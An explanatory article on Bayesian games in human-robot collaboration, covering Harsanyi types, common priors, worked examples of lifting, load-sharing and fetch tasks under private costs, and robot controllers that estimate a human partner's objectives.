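# Bayesian games in human-robot interaction: equilibria when neither agent knows the other's objective

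## What is a Bayesian game, and what can a person and a robot not know about each other?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of agents whose choices affect one another, in which at least one agent does not fully know what the others want. Economists developed it in the 1960s for problems such as price competition and bargaining. Roboticists now apply it to people and robots that work side by side.

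Suppose a person and a robot have to lift a table together. The person may have a bad back or be in a hurry. The robot may be low on battery, or its designers may have given it a heavy penalty for any risk of dropping things. Each of these facts changes what that agent should do, but the other agent cannot observe it. If the robot lifts slowly, the person cannot tell whether it is saving effort, is unconcerned about delay, or is avoiding risk. Likewise, if the person hangs back, the robot cannot tell why.

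### Nash equilibrium, and where it stalls

In game theory, a game consists of the agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. Roboticists usually call it a reward, or a cost if the sign is flipped. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

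Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, apply Nash equilibrium to a robot and a person who pick up and place objects in the same small space, each with a separate goal. They state that this requires both agents to act rationally and to know each other's goals.

To pick a best action, the person has to predict the robot's action, which requires knowing the robot's payoffs. A rough guess at those payoffs may not be enough, because the robot is guessing too. John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, thought this was why the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he described an infinite regress. One player's choice depends on what that player expects the other's payoffs to be (a first-order expectation),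 on what the player thinks the other expects about the player's own payoffs (a second-order expectation), and so on without end. Written as probabilities, each level after the first is a distribution over the possible distributions one level down.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi avoided the regress by treating each agent's private information as the result of a random draw. His model puts everything private about an agent into one variable, called its type. Before play begins, each agent's type is drawn from a probability distribution that both agents know, called the common prior. Each agent sees its own type but not the other's, and then they act. The person still does not know what the robot wants, but does know the probabilities from which the robot's type was drawn. Every level of "what I think you think" follows from the common prior, so the modeler does not have to specify each level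 separately.

According to the economics reference site Econlib, Harsanyi started from John Nash's papers of the early 1950s, in which each player knows the others' preferences, and asked what would change if the players didn't know them. Harsanyi and Nash shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics with Reinhard Selten.

In robotics, a type is usually the set of weights in an agent's reward function, written θ. These typically include the agent's effort cost, which is the weight it puts on its own exertion. Harsanyi defined types more broadly, to include an agent's beliefs about its partner as well as its payoffs. His definition also allowed for a player who knows that a partner wants more money but not how much risk the partner would take to get it. A type can even represent a missing ability. If an agent cannot take some action, the modeller can leave the action in the game and assign it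 a payoff so low that the agent would never choose it. A robot with a gripper too weak for the table can then be modelled in much the same way as a robot with an enormous effort cost.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the draw of types a metaphor. The players did not start out equally ignorant and then learn their types, but equilibrium can be analyzed "as if" they had. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It treats a Bayesian game as a distribution over tasks, and types as parts of the starting state that only one agent can see. Which parts are hidden from the other agent determines whether engineers can train a robot against one fixed partner or need a range of partners.

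A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action to every type, including the types the agent turns out not to have. The partner cannot tell which type it faces, so it has to reckon with all of them. A Bayesian equilibrium is a strategy for each agent such that every type's action is optimal on average. Write $a_h$ and $a_r$ for the actions of the human and the robot, $u_h$ for the human's payoff, and stars for equilibrium strategies. The human's half of the condition is

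$$a_h^*(\theta_h) \in \arg\max_{a_h} \sum_{\theta_r} P(\theta_r \mid \theta_h)\; u_h\big(a_h,\, a_r^*(\theta_r);\, \theta_h, \theta_r\big),$$

and the robot's half is the same with the roles swapped. In words: take each type the robot might be, look up what that type does, work out the payoff, and weight it by how likely that type is.

The term $P(\theta_r \mid \theta_h)$ is the human's belief, the probabilities the human currently assigns to the robot's possible types. It is conditional on $\theta_h because an agent's own type can be evidence about its partner's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which each player has two types, and three of the four combinations have probability 1/3 while the fourth never occurs. One type of first player therefore considers the second player's two types equally likely, while the other type is certain of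 the second player's type. If the types are independent, each agent's initial belief is the prior over its partner's type.

### Lift or wait

Suppose the robot has two types, ready and busy. With probability p it is ready, and gains by lifting the table whether or not the human does. Otherwise it is busy and leaves the table alone. The human has a single type, and gets 1 if both lift, −2 for lifting alone and 0 for waiting.

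The robot's strategy is immediate: lift if ready, otherwise don't. The human's expected payoff from lifting is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-2) = 3p - 2,$$

which reaches zero at p = 2/3. So the human lifts if p is at least 2/3 and waits if it is lower (at exactly 2/3 either choice is as good). At p = 0.9 lifting is worth 0.7. At p = 0.5 it is worth −0.5, and the human stands still even though half the robots would have helped.

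A human who could see the robot's type would lift with the ready robots and wait with the busy ones, for an average payoff of p. Not seeing the type lowers that average by p when p is below the threshold, because the human misses good lifts, and by 2(1 − p) when p is above it, because the human sometimes lifts alone. Knowing the type therefore helps most when p is at the threshold, where it raises the average payoff by 2/3 of a point.

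The threshold depends on the human's payoffs. If the human loses L by lifting alone, they lift when p is at least L/(1 + L), which is one third when L is 0.5 and five sixths when L is 5. The hiring example in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes has the same structure. A firm gains 1 from an able worker who works and loses 1 on a less able one who shirks, so it hires if the chance of an able worker is at least one half.

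### When the agents act more than once

Most joint work lasts longer than one move, and early moves are evidence. Let p be 0.5, so that the human would wait, and suppose the robot now rolls up to its end of the table. If ready robots do this nine times in ten and busy ones three times in ten, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75,$$

and the human lifts.

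The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 are the weak point because they describe the robot's strategy, which the robot may choose with the human's belief in mind. A busy robot that gains from having the human lift has a reason to approach the table anyway. If busy and ready robots approached equally often, the approach would be no evidence of which type the robot is, and the human's belief would stay at 0.5.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies both the agents' strategies and their beliefs. Each agent's action must be optimal given its belief at every point in the game, and beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call finding such equilibria for human-robot interaction an open challenge because the physical state and the beliefs evolve together.

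Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an action that has zero probability in equilibrium. Suppose that in equilibrium no robot of either type ever tips the table on its side, and this one does. Applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero, so the human may believe anything about the robot's type, and different beliefs can support quite different equilibria. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, finds that applied work is still ambiguous on this point, and that some articles name the concept without defining it. For games in which everyone sees all actions and the types are independent, the standard definition comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1991). Among other things, it requires the belief about an agent's type in each round to depend only on the public history and that agent's own latest action. Watson also wants to be able to exclude equilibria in which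 a surprising move signals something the mover could not have known. For example, a robot's odd behaviour should not change anyone's belief about the weight of the table if the robot has never touched it.

### Who is in the dark

Only the human is uncertain in the lift-or-wait game, and a good deal of robotics research studies this kind of one-sided uncertainty. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) assume that the robot knows both agents' reward weights, while the human knows only their own and the distribution that generates the robot's. They then compare robots that hold different models of the human, including a model in which the human trusts the robot. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023), both agents know the shared reward, and the human knows the prior over robot types but not the robot's actual type. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling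 of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot knows the common payoff table perfectly, while the human's version may be wrong and the human learns the entries over repeated rounds.

In other work, the robot is the one missing information. In an assistance game, the robot's only aim is to serve the human's objective, which only the human knows at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies such games and, following earlier work, assumes that both players know the prior over possible objectives. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) has a robot infer which task a person is heading for from the distance to each task and the person's direction of movement. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) goes further by having the robot plan its own moves to steer the person towards decision points that reveal their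 goal.

Two-sided uncertainty, where neither agent knows the other's type, is harder than the other two cases and does not reduce to them. In a two-sided version of the table game, a ready robot gets 1 for lifting together and −2 for lifting alone, as the human did before. The human now has two types: a relaxed human loses 0.5 by lifting alone, and a cautious one loses 5. The robot is ready with probability 0.7 and, independently, the human is relaxed with probability 0.5.

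The cautious human lifts only if the robot is at least five-sixths likely to lift too. The robot lifts at most 70% of the time, so the cautious human waits. The robot can therefore expect help at most half the time. It needs a two-thirds chance, so it waits even when it is ready. The relaxed human can follow this reasoning and waits as well. In 35% of draws, the robot is ready and the human is relaxed, so both would gain by lifting the table together, but neither moves. If either agent could see the other's type, there would be an equilibrium in which this pair lifts.

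Much of the robotics literature solves the case where only one agent is uncertain about the other's objective, sometimes while describing a situation where both are. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, observe that existing methods often treat one agent as an expert who already knows what the other wants, which biases the estimates when both are learning. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of methods in which a robot estimates a person's reward weights while assuming that the person knows the robot's.

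The table shows how the bias arises. A human who is willing to help hesitates if they think there is only a 50% chance that the robot is ready. If the robot assumes the human knows it is ready, it can explain the hesitation only by concluding that the human dislikes lifting, when in fact the human was unsure whether the robot was ready.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a construction task in which both sides have private goals. A human and a robot that reasons with a large language model take turns, and each has a target view that the other cannot see. All moves and messages are public. The robot narrows the human's possible targets to those compatible with its own, so its own type is evidence about the human's. To update its belief, it still needs a model of how a person with a given target would act.

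### Hidden actions and rival equilibria

An unknown objective is easy to confuse with two other problems.

A person and a robot may not know each other's objectives, and they may also not see each other's actions. Harsanyi called information incomplete when players do not know the rules of the game, including the payoffs, and imperfect when they do not know the earlier moves. His lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information by treating whatever the players do not know about the game as the result of an unseen move by chance. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives an example in which information is only imperfect. A pursuer and an evader have directly opposed objectives, so each knows what the other wants, but each has only a partial view of the other's position and speed. In one simulation, the pursuer began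 with a wrong estimate of the evader's velocity and swung off the straight line it would otherwise have taken, and the average total cost rose from 38.47 to 104.52. Both problems can occur together in the hide-and-seek task in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, where the robot does not know the human's goal and may also lack a reliable record of the human's past moves.

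The second problem is not knowing which equilibrium the partner is following. Suppose both agents at the table are ready, both know it, and each would lose by lifting alone. Then "both lift" and "both wait" are both Nash equilibria, so the person may not know what to do even though they know all the payoffs. Bansal and colleagues found several equilibria in their pick-and-place task, some letting the robot reach its goal first and others favouring the person. If each agent follows the one it prefers, they are likely to collide, so the robot infers from the person's movements which equilibrium the person is following.

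Adding types to a game does not remove the problem of equilibrium selection, because a Bayesian game can also have more than one equilibrium. The hiring example from MIT OpenCourseWare has a second Bayesian equilibrium, in which the firm never hires and the worker would shirk regardless of ability. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) gives the example of a person walking straight at a robot. The robot's model may rate passing on the left and on the right as equally good, while the person has a habit of going to one side. Losey and Sadigh assume that both agents settle on the same equilibrium, whereas the 2020 paper treats the equilibrium as a hidden state for the robot to infer.

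### Why should they share a prior?

This analysis depends heavily on the common prior, which looks like the least natural assumption for a person who has just met a robot. The person's expectations about robots may come from films or a robot vacuum cleaner, while the robot's expectations about people come from the data its makers had. If the person thinks the robot is ready with probability 0.5, but the robot takes the person's probability to be 0.9, the robot will expect the person to lift, but the person won't, even though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

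Economists have had the same argument for decades. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities. Faruk Gul goes further in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. He argues that if types are only a way of writing down what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, there was never an earlier stage at which the agents held a prior, so it is hard to say what assuming a common one means.

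The usual defence of a common prior is that apparent differences in priors are differences in information that the modeller has left out, a position that notes from Ohio State University attribute to Harsanyi. For example, if a person once watched a similar robot drop a box, the modeller can include that experience in the person's type, and the prior can be common again. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi recommended a common-prior model unless there are special reasons against it, but showed that the theory extends to cases where no common prior exists. The assumption also has mathematical support, because if two agents' priors rule out the same possibilities, then for any finite depth, some common-prior model reproduces their beliefs about each other to that depth. Using such a model would therefore make no difference to a robot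 that reasons three levels deep.

Most robotics papers assume the prior without justifying it. Soltanian and Zhang, whose agents both start from the same estimates, say this is reasonable when there is strong prior knowledge or when engineers have designed the agents to coordinate. For human-robot interaction, where the starting estimates are uncertain, they point to methods that model how the person learns. A shared prior can also be wrong. For example, Chen and colleagues study pairs of aggressive drivers who each believe the other is not aggressive.

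The defence seems strongest where the lottery is close to a real one. In a warehouse where about thirty of the forty robots are free at any moment, workers who have been there a month know the odds, and the robots' designers can look them up. Moving the disagreement into the type keeps the mathematics consistent for a first-time user with a newly unpacked machine, but the robot still has to find out what that person believes.

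## How do two agents share a load when neither knows what effort costs the other?

Two agents who carry a load together both benefit when it moves, but each bears the cost of its own effort. In the table game above, they could only lift or wait. If they can instead choose how hard to push, and neither knows the other's effort cost, the agent with the higher cost does a larger share of the work than it would if both costs were known. The worked example showing this is an original calculation, not a result from the literature.

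Suppose a load needs one unit of force in total, and two agents push with forces $u_1$ and $u_2$. Agent i pays

$$(1-u_1-u_2)^2 + \theta_i u_i^2.$$

The first term is the square of the remaining error, the part of the job that neither agent has done, and it counts equally for both agents. The second term is the agent's own effort, weighted by its effort cost θ. An agent is either type 1 or type 5, and the same effort makes this term five times as large for type 5 as for type 1.

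### When both agents can see the costs

Agent 1 takes $u_2$ as fixed and picks the push at which its cost stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(1-u_1-u_2) + 2\theta_1 u_1 = 0.$$

Write e for the remaining error, $1-u_1-u_2$. The condition then says $u_1 = e/\theta_1$, and likewise $u_2 = e/\theta_2$. Putting both back into the definition of e gives

$$e = \frac{1}{1 + 1/\theta_1 + 1/\theta_2}.$$

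Two type 1 agents push 1/3 each and leave a third of the job undone. When a type 1 agent is paired with a type 5 agent, the type 1 agent pushes 0.45 and the type 5 agent pushes 0.09. Two type 5 agents push 0.14 each.

All these pairs push less than would minimize their combined cost. If two type 1 agents each pushed 0.4, each agent's cost would be 0.200 instead of 0.222. But either could then lower its own cost further by pushing less, because half the benefit of its push goes to its partner.

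### When neither agent can

Each agent now knows only its own effort cost. Each is type 1 or type 5 with equal probability, independently of the other, and both know these odds.

Let m be the partner's mean push. In a Bayesian equilibrium each type minimises its expected cost, so the condition becomes

$$-2(1-u_i-m) + 2\theta_i u_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_i = \frac{1-m}{1+\theta_i}.$$

The agent's best action depends only on the mean of its partner's push. The spread around that mean raises the agent's expected cost, but by the same amount whatever the agent does.

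To find m, average the formula over the two types. Type 1 divides by 2 and type 5 divides by 6, so

$$m = (1-m)\cdot\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac16\right) = \frac{1-m}{3},$$

which gives m = 1/4. A type 1 agent therefore pushes (3/4)/2 = 3/8, and a type 5 agent pushes (3/4)/6 = 1/8. This is the only equilibrium, so the agents have no problem of equilibrium selection here.

| Types | Pushes, costs known | Error | Costs | Pushes, costs private | Error | Costs |
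|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222, 0.222 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.203, 0.203 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.455, 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.413, 0.248 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.391, 0.328 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.143, 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.612, 0.612 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.641, 0.641 |

Two type 1 agents do better when neither knows the other's type. Each pushes harder in case its partner is a type 5, which partly offsets their tendency to leave effort to each other. Two type 5 agents do worse under the same uncertainty because each relies partly on the chance that its partner is strong.

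How hard an agent pushes depends on the odds of each partner type as well as on the types themselves. A type 1 agent pushes 0.341 if nine partners in ten are type 1, but 0.417 if only one in ten is.

### Why a willing agent would rather look reluctant

The expected costs are averages over the partners an agent might meet. The last two rows of the next table add the one-sided case, in which the human's effort cost is public and only the robot's is private.

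| Who knows what | Type 1 pays | Type 5 pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs known | 0.318 | 0.430 | 0.374 |
| Both costs private | 0.297 | 0.484 | 0.391 |
| Only the robot's private: robot | 0.285 | 0.474 | 0.380 |
| Only the robot's private: human | 0.330 | 0.437 | 0.383 |

Privacy helps type 1, hurts type 5 and makes the average slightly worse, because the partner can't adjust its effort to the other agent's type. A partner that can see the type pushes 0.212 on average beside a type 1 and 0.299 beside a type 5. A partner that can't see it pushes 0.25 in both cases, so the type 1 agent gets more help than it would if its type were visible, and the type 5 agent gets less.

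A low-cost agent wants to look high-cost. Suppose a type 1 agent convinces a type 1 partner that it is a type 5, and the partner thinks both types are common knowledge. The partner then pushes 0.455 instead of 0.333, so the deceiver can cut its own push from 0.333 to 0.273. The deceiver's cost falls from 0.222 to 0.149, while the partner's rises from 0.222 to 0.281.

A type 5 agent also wants its partner to think it is a type 5. Both types would therefore say "this is hard for me", so the partner learns nothing from hearing it. But if robots could display a trustworthy battery gauge, those with low batteries would show it, and a partner could infer that a robot hiding its gauge did not have a low battery.

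In the one-sided rows, costs depend on which agent doesn't know the other's type. A low-cost robot has its lowest cost, 0.285, when it knows the human's type but the human doesn't know the robot's. The low-cost human working with such robots has a cost of 0.330, which is higher than under full openness, where both agents know both types. Averaged over its own types, the robot's cost is also higher than under full openness, so a designer who must choose before knowing the robot's type should prefer openness. Losey and Sadigh's simulated table-pushing task has the same one-sided structure.

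### From one push to a whole carry

A real carry consists of many pushes, and each one changes the distance that the next has to cover. Control engineers usually handle this with a linear-quadratic game. The load's next state depends linearly on its present state and the forces, and each agent's cost is quadratic in the tracking error and its own force. Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat the load as a mass with damping that responds to the sum of the human's and the robot's forces. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, use a more general version of the same set-up. Leaving out the terms that handle a moving target, it reads

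$$\dot{\xi} = A\xi + B(u_h+u_r), \qquad J_i = \tfrac12\int \left(\xi^\top Q_i\,\xi + u_i^\top R_i u_i\right)dt.$$

Here ξ collects the errors in position and velocity, $Q_i$ is the weight agent i puts on them, and $R_i$ is its effort cost. In equilibrium each agent's force is a fixed rule applied to the current error,

$$u_i = -R_i^{-1}B^\top P_i\,\xi,$$

and the matrix in front of ξ is the agent's feedback gain. The matrices $P_h$ and $P_r$ measure how much a given error will eventually cost each agent. They solve a pair of Riccati equations, the standard equations of optimal control, which have to be solved together because the cost of an error to one agent depends on how hard the other will work to remove it.

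A single dimension is enough to see the coupling. Let x be the distance still to go. With no pushes it becomes ax at the next step, so a = 1 describes a load that stays where it is. Each agent pays $x^2 + \theta_i u_i^2$ per step and pushes $u_i = K_i x$. If $P_i$ is the future cost to agent i per unit of squared distance, the best gain is

$$K_i = \frac{P_i\,(a-K_j)}{\theta_i+P_i}.$$

Agent i works on the error its partner leaves, $a-K_j$ per unit of current error, and works harder when leftover error carries a larger penalty later. One step earlier, $P_i$ is $1+\theta_iK_i^2+P_i(a-K_1-K_2)^2$, where the $P_i$ in the formula is the value from the later step. The one-push example is this calculation run once, starting from $P_i=1$.

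If the task continues indefinitely, with a = 1 and known types, two type 1 agents each remove 36% of the remaining distance at every step. When a type 1 agent is paired with a type 5, the type 1 removes 55% and the type 5 removes 9%. That ratio is about six to one, compared with exactly five to one for a single push. The high-cost agent can leave slightly more of the work to its partner because the partner will still be there at the next step.

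The repeated game can again have several equilibria. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, study this one-dimensional game for any number of players and give a method that finds every equilibrium in linear feedback rules. With two players, there are at most three such equilibria. Solving their equations for two type 1 agents gives a single equilibrium until a exceeds about 2.4, which means that the error more than doubles at each step if neither agent acts, much as when a tall wardrobe has begun to tip.

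At a = 3 there are three equilibria. In one, both agents have a gain of 1.30. In the other two, one agent has a gain of 2.22 and the other has a gain of 0.45. The agent with the higher gain has a cost of 6.65 per unit of squared initial error, and its partner has a cost of 1.35, even though they are the same type and both know it. An observer who compared only their forces would wrongly conclude that the agent with the higher gain found the work much easier.

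A deadline can determine how the agents split the load. According to *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025), a game with a fixed last step has a unique feedback equilibrium exactly when the equations for the gains, solved backwards from that step, have a unique solution at every step. In the one-dimensional carry, that solution is always unique, so two identical agents with a fixed finishing time must share the load equally.

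Cavalagli and colleagues also warn that agents who discount future costs heavily enough can be in equilibrium at finite cost while the load drifts further and further from its target. When each step counts half as much as the one before, their condition for ruling this out covers every effort cost below 4, so it would cover type 1 agents but not type 5.

### Robots that estimate the partner's control law

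A robot needs the human's gain to compute its own, but it isn't given that gain. *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, by Yanan Li, Etienne Burdet and three colleagues (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2019), addresses this problem. The University of Sussex describes the obstacle as the robot's inability to know the human's intentions.

*Game Theory Helps Robot Design*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, explains the method. The robot moves a handle in a reaching task. It attributes to the human any difference between the handle's actual movement and the movement its own motor should produce. It uses these differences to estimate the human's strategy and adjusts its own. In simulations, the controller kept up when the human's capability changed slowly and when progress was erratic. In experiments with healthy people, it gave more help to users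 who weren't strong enough for the task and switched from helping to challenging them as they got stronger.

Musić and Hirche extended the estimator from reaching to following a moving target. Their version continually predicts the load's motion from its current estimate of the human's gain. When the load departs from the prediction, the program corrects the estimate in proportion to both the departure and the current tracking error. It then feeds the new estimate into the Riccati equations to get the robot's gain, and repeats.

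In a simulation with human gains of 10 and 5 on position and velocity, the estimates converged to the true values. In the experiment, a human operator held a haptic device (a handle that can push back) and followed a target whose motion combined eight sine waves. The robot's help improved the tracking, and its gains settled to constant values.

Musić and Hirche interpret the constant gains as a sign that the partners had reached an equilibrium, but this seems too generous, because constant gains show only that the estimate has stopped changing. That would also happen if the human had a fixed habit and ignored the robot's strategy. Musić and Hirche themselves say it is unclear whether people follow the equilibrium rule, and they object that earlier studies of human movement do not support the cost function Li and colleagues assumed for reaching.

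This kind of estimator can't identify the human's gain when the error is zero. The human's force is the gain times the error, so the force is also zero and every gain fits the data equally well. Musić and Hirche built their target from many sine waves so that errors would keep occurring. Hafs and colleagues mention the resulting paradox in earlier game-based controllers, where the robot can't identify the human's cost when the pair does the task well.

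### A control law is not an objective

A robot can use an estimated gain to describe what the human is doing now, but it needs the human's objective to predict what the human would do if the robot changed its behaviour. In the one-push example, a type 1 human pushes 0.33 beside a type 1 robot and 0.45 beside a type 5 robot. The human's effort cost is the same in both cases, and a robot could predict one push from the other only by using that effort cost.

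Some controllers do estimate their partner's objective. In an earlier paper, Li, Tee and colleagues estimated it from the measured force between human and robot, and adapted the robot's objective to match. Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, recover every player's cost weights from recorded motion. They first fit the feedback gains and then find the weights that would make those gains an equilibrium. This method can handle the tipping wardrobe because the equilibrium conditions link an agent's effort cost to both its own gain and its partner's. It would correctly return equal costs for the two agents with gains of 2.22 and 0.45.

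However, their guarantee applies only when each player can act directly on every component of the state. A person pushing a table changes its velocity directly but its position only through the velocity, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary carrying. The method also assumes that the players are already in equilibrium.

Hafs and colleagues tested a controller of this kind on 30 people, each with one wrist in a motorised exoskeleton that carried a 1 kg load. The participants moved the wrist up and down to follow a target on a screen. The controller solved the game for a candidate set of human costs, compared the predicted movement with the person's recent movement, and adjusted the costs to fit, repeating these steps several times. It fixed the person's effort cost at 1 and estimated how much they cared about position error, which amounts to estimating their effort cost relative to accuracy.

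The robot's objective could also include the human's effort, with a setting λ that ran from 0 (the robot mainly saves its own effort) to 1 (it mainly saves the human's). This term affects what the robot does over time, because reducing the error now means the human pushes less later. It would have no effect in a one-push game, since the robot can't alter a push the human makes at the same moment. In the equations, the term acts as an extra weight on the error.

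In the first experiment, ten people alternated between taking part and going limp. The estimated weight rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell quickly when they stopped. In the second, with twenty people, the estimates took about 20 seconds to settle, and differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variation. The participants used less torque and tracked the target better with the robot's help. In the third, the same twenty people tried four values of λ. More assistance made the participants push less and the robot push more, with little change in tracking.

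The third experiment casts doubt on the idea that the robot was measuring a private type. The estimated weight fell as λ rose, but if people had fixed objectives and played the equilibrium, it should have stayed the same and only the forces should have changed. Either the participants cared less about accuracy when the robot did more, or they weren't responding to the robot in the way the model assumes. Still, the estimate seems to capture something stable about a person, because people with high estimates at one setting below λ = 1 tended to have high estimates at the others, though this link disappeared at λ = 1. The model's predictions of the participants' torque were also off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, and were mostly too low.

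### When the load must not drop

Under all of these cost functions, an agent can trade effort against error. Two agents carrying a long plank by its ends have less freedom, because they have to stay one plank-length apart. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, model this as a game with shared constraints. Each agent's cost function penalizes its distance from its own destination and its own acceleration, while both agents must stay the right distance apart and keep every point of the payload clear of obstacles.

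In the one-push example, we can replace the penalty for error with a shared constraint that the pushes add up to at least 1, leaving each agent with only the effort cost $\theta_i u_i^2$. Any split that adds up to exactly 1 is then an equilibrium, since neither agent can push less without violating the constraint and neither wants to push harder. The effort costs therefore no longer determine how the agents share the load.

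Pustilnik and Borrelli choose among the equilibria with a number α, the human's share of responsibility. It divides up the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that a constraint has in each agent's choices. In the one-push version, the human would push α and the robot 1 − α if their objectives penalized effort equally. At α = 0.5, the standard solution, both treat the constraint alike. At α = 0.05, the robot does nearly everything needed to satisfy it.

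In the simulations, a human limited to 1.5 metres per second and a robot that could go twice as fast carried a 3-metre payload. In the most demanding test, the human followed a preset path with random jolts and ignored the robot. Over 200 runs at each setting, the pair avoided all obstacles in 75% of runs at α = 0.05, 73% at 0.1, 71.5% at 0.3 and 59.5% at 0.5. The first three figures are too close to tell apart with 200 runs, but the drop at 0.5 is real. At 0.5, the robot waits for the human to do their half, which the human in this test never does. The robot's average effort was also highest at 0.5, presumably because correcting late takes more force.

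The test favours small α because the simulated human doesn't respond to anything. It also doesn't involve private objectives, since the robot knows the human's costs and the designer sets α. Making the effort costs private would have no effect on the one-push version. If the pushes must add up to at least 1 whichever types meet, each agent has to push enough to reach 1 even with the partner type that pushes least, so both of its own types push the same amount.

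### Which of these objectives are really private?

In the controllers of Li, Musić and Hafs, the robot starts without knowing the human's control law or costs. None of the controllers models the human's beliefs about the robot's objective. They compute the human's equilibrium gain as if the human already knew how the robot would respond, which is the assumption behind a conservative robot.

This causes the same bias as in the table game. In the one-push example, when both costs are private, a type 1 human pushes 0.375. From that push, a type 5 robot that thinks the human knows the robot's cost would infer that the human's effort cost is 1.39, while a type 1 robot with the same belief would infer 0.83. The true value is 1. With continuous contact, the human may learn the robot's cost quickly enough to shrink the error, though none of the three controllers models that learning.

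*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two robots carry an object towards a common goal and one has a hidden physical limitation rather than a hidden objective. A capable partner may compensate so well that the limitation hardly shows in the limited robot's own movements, so the observer has to watch both robots. The same is true of effort costs when the carriers know each other's types. If a type 1 agent pushes 0.45 instead of 0.33, the observer can tell that its partner is a type 5.

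The closest match to sharing a load when effort costs are private comes from a pursuit-evasion game. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study two players with directly opposed aims, one of whom has a private type. The type determines how much force that player gets for a given effort. The opponent sees the force but not the effort, so in effect doesn't know the player's effort cost. Milzman and Maity prove that any equilibrium of the kind they study has two phases. At first, both types produce the same force, which reveals nothing about the type. After some moment, the type is known and the players are in an ordinary game of complete information. In their example, the best moment to reveal the type is partway through the chase.

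In their result, only one player has private information, and that player chooses its plan before learning its type. It may want to abandon the plan once it knows its type, a question they leave for later. A full treatment would need a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but they call the theory of such equilibria "largely underdeveloped" for games in continuous time. The familiar difficulty is deciding what to believe after a move that no type should have made, and with continuous forces there are infinitely many such moves.

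A cooperative carry gives the low-cost agent a different reason to hide its type. Both agents want the load to arrive, and the high-cost agent has nothing to conceal. Suppose the two agents from the one-push example move two loads in a row and can feel each other's force. If they push 3/8 or 1/8 on the first load, as in the equilibrium above, each learns the other's type before the second. A type 1 agent could push 1/8 on the first load to pass for a type 5. It would lose 0.125 on that load and gain about 0.060 on the second, so pretending is worthwhile only if the second load matters more than about 2.1 times as much as the first.

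## Who takes which task when costs are private?

Many jobs go entirely to one agent or the other, unlike a load that two agents can split in any proportion. If a part has to be fetched from the storeroom, for example, a second trip is wasted. When each agent knows only its own cost of going, the pair can do worse by responding to those costs than by following a fixed rule that ignores them. The fetch game below shows how. It is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, which economists have long studied, but the figures are original calculations.

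### The fetch game

A person and a robot each gain 1 if at least one of them fetches a part. An agent that goes incurs its own cost c, which is its type. The two costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both agents know this distribution. They decide at the same time whether to go, without talking.

An agent that goes gets 1 − c for certain. An agent that stays gets 1 if its partner goes and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is q, the probability that its partner goes. It should therefore go when c is below 1 − q. An agent that goes whenever its cost is below some threshold t does so with probability t, because costs are uniform. In a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium both agents use the same threshold, so

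$$t = 1 - t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t = \tfrac12.$$

Each agent then goes half the time. In a quarter of cases neither agent fetches the part, and in another quarter both do. The pair gets the part three quarters of the time, which is worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 to them together. An agent that goes has an average cost of 1/4, so the pair's expected cost is 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.25. Their expected total payoff is 1.25.

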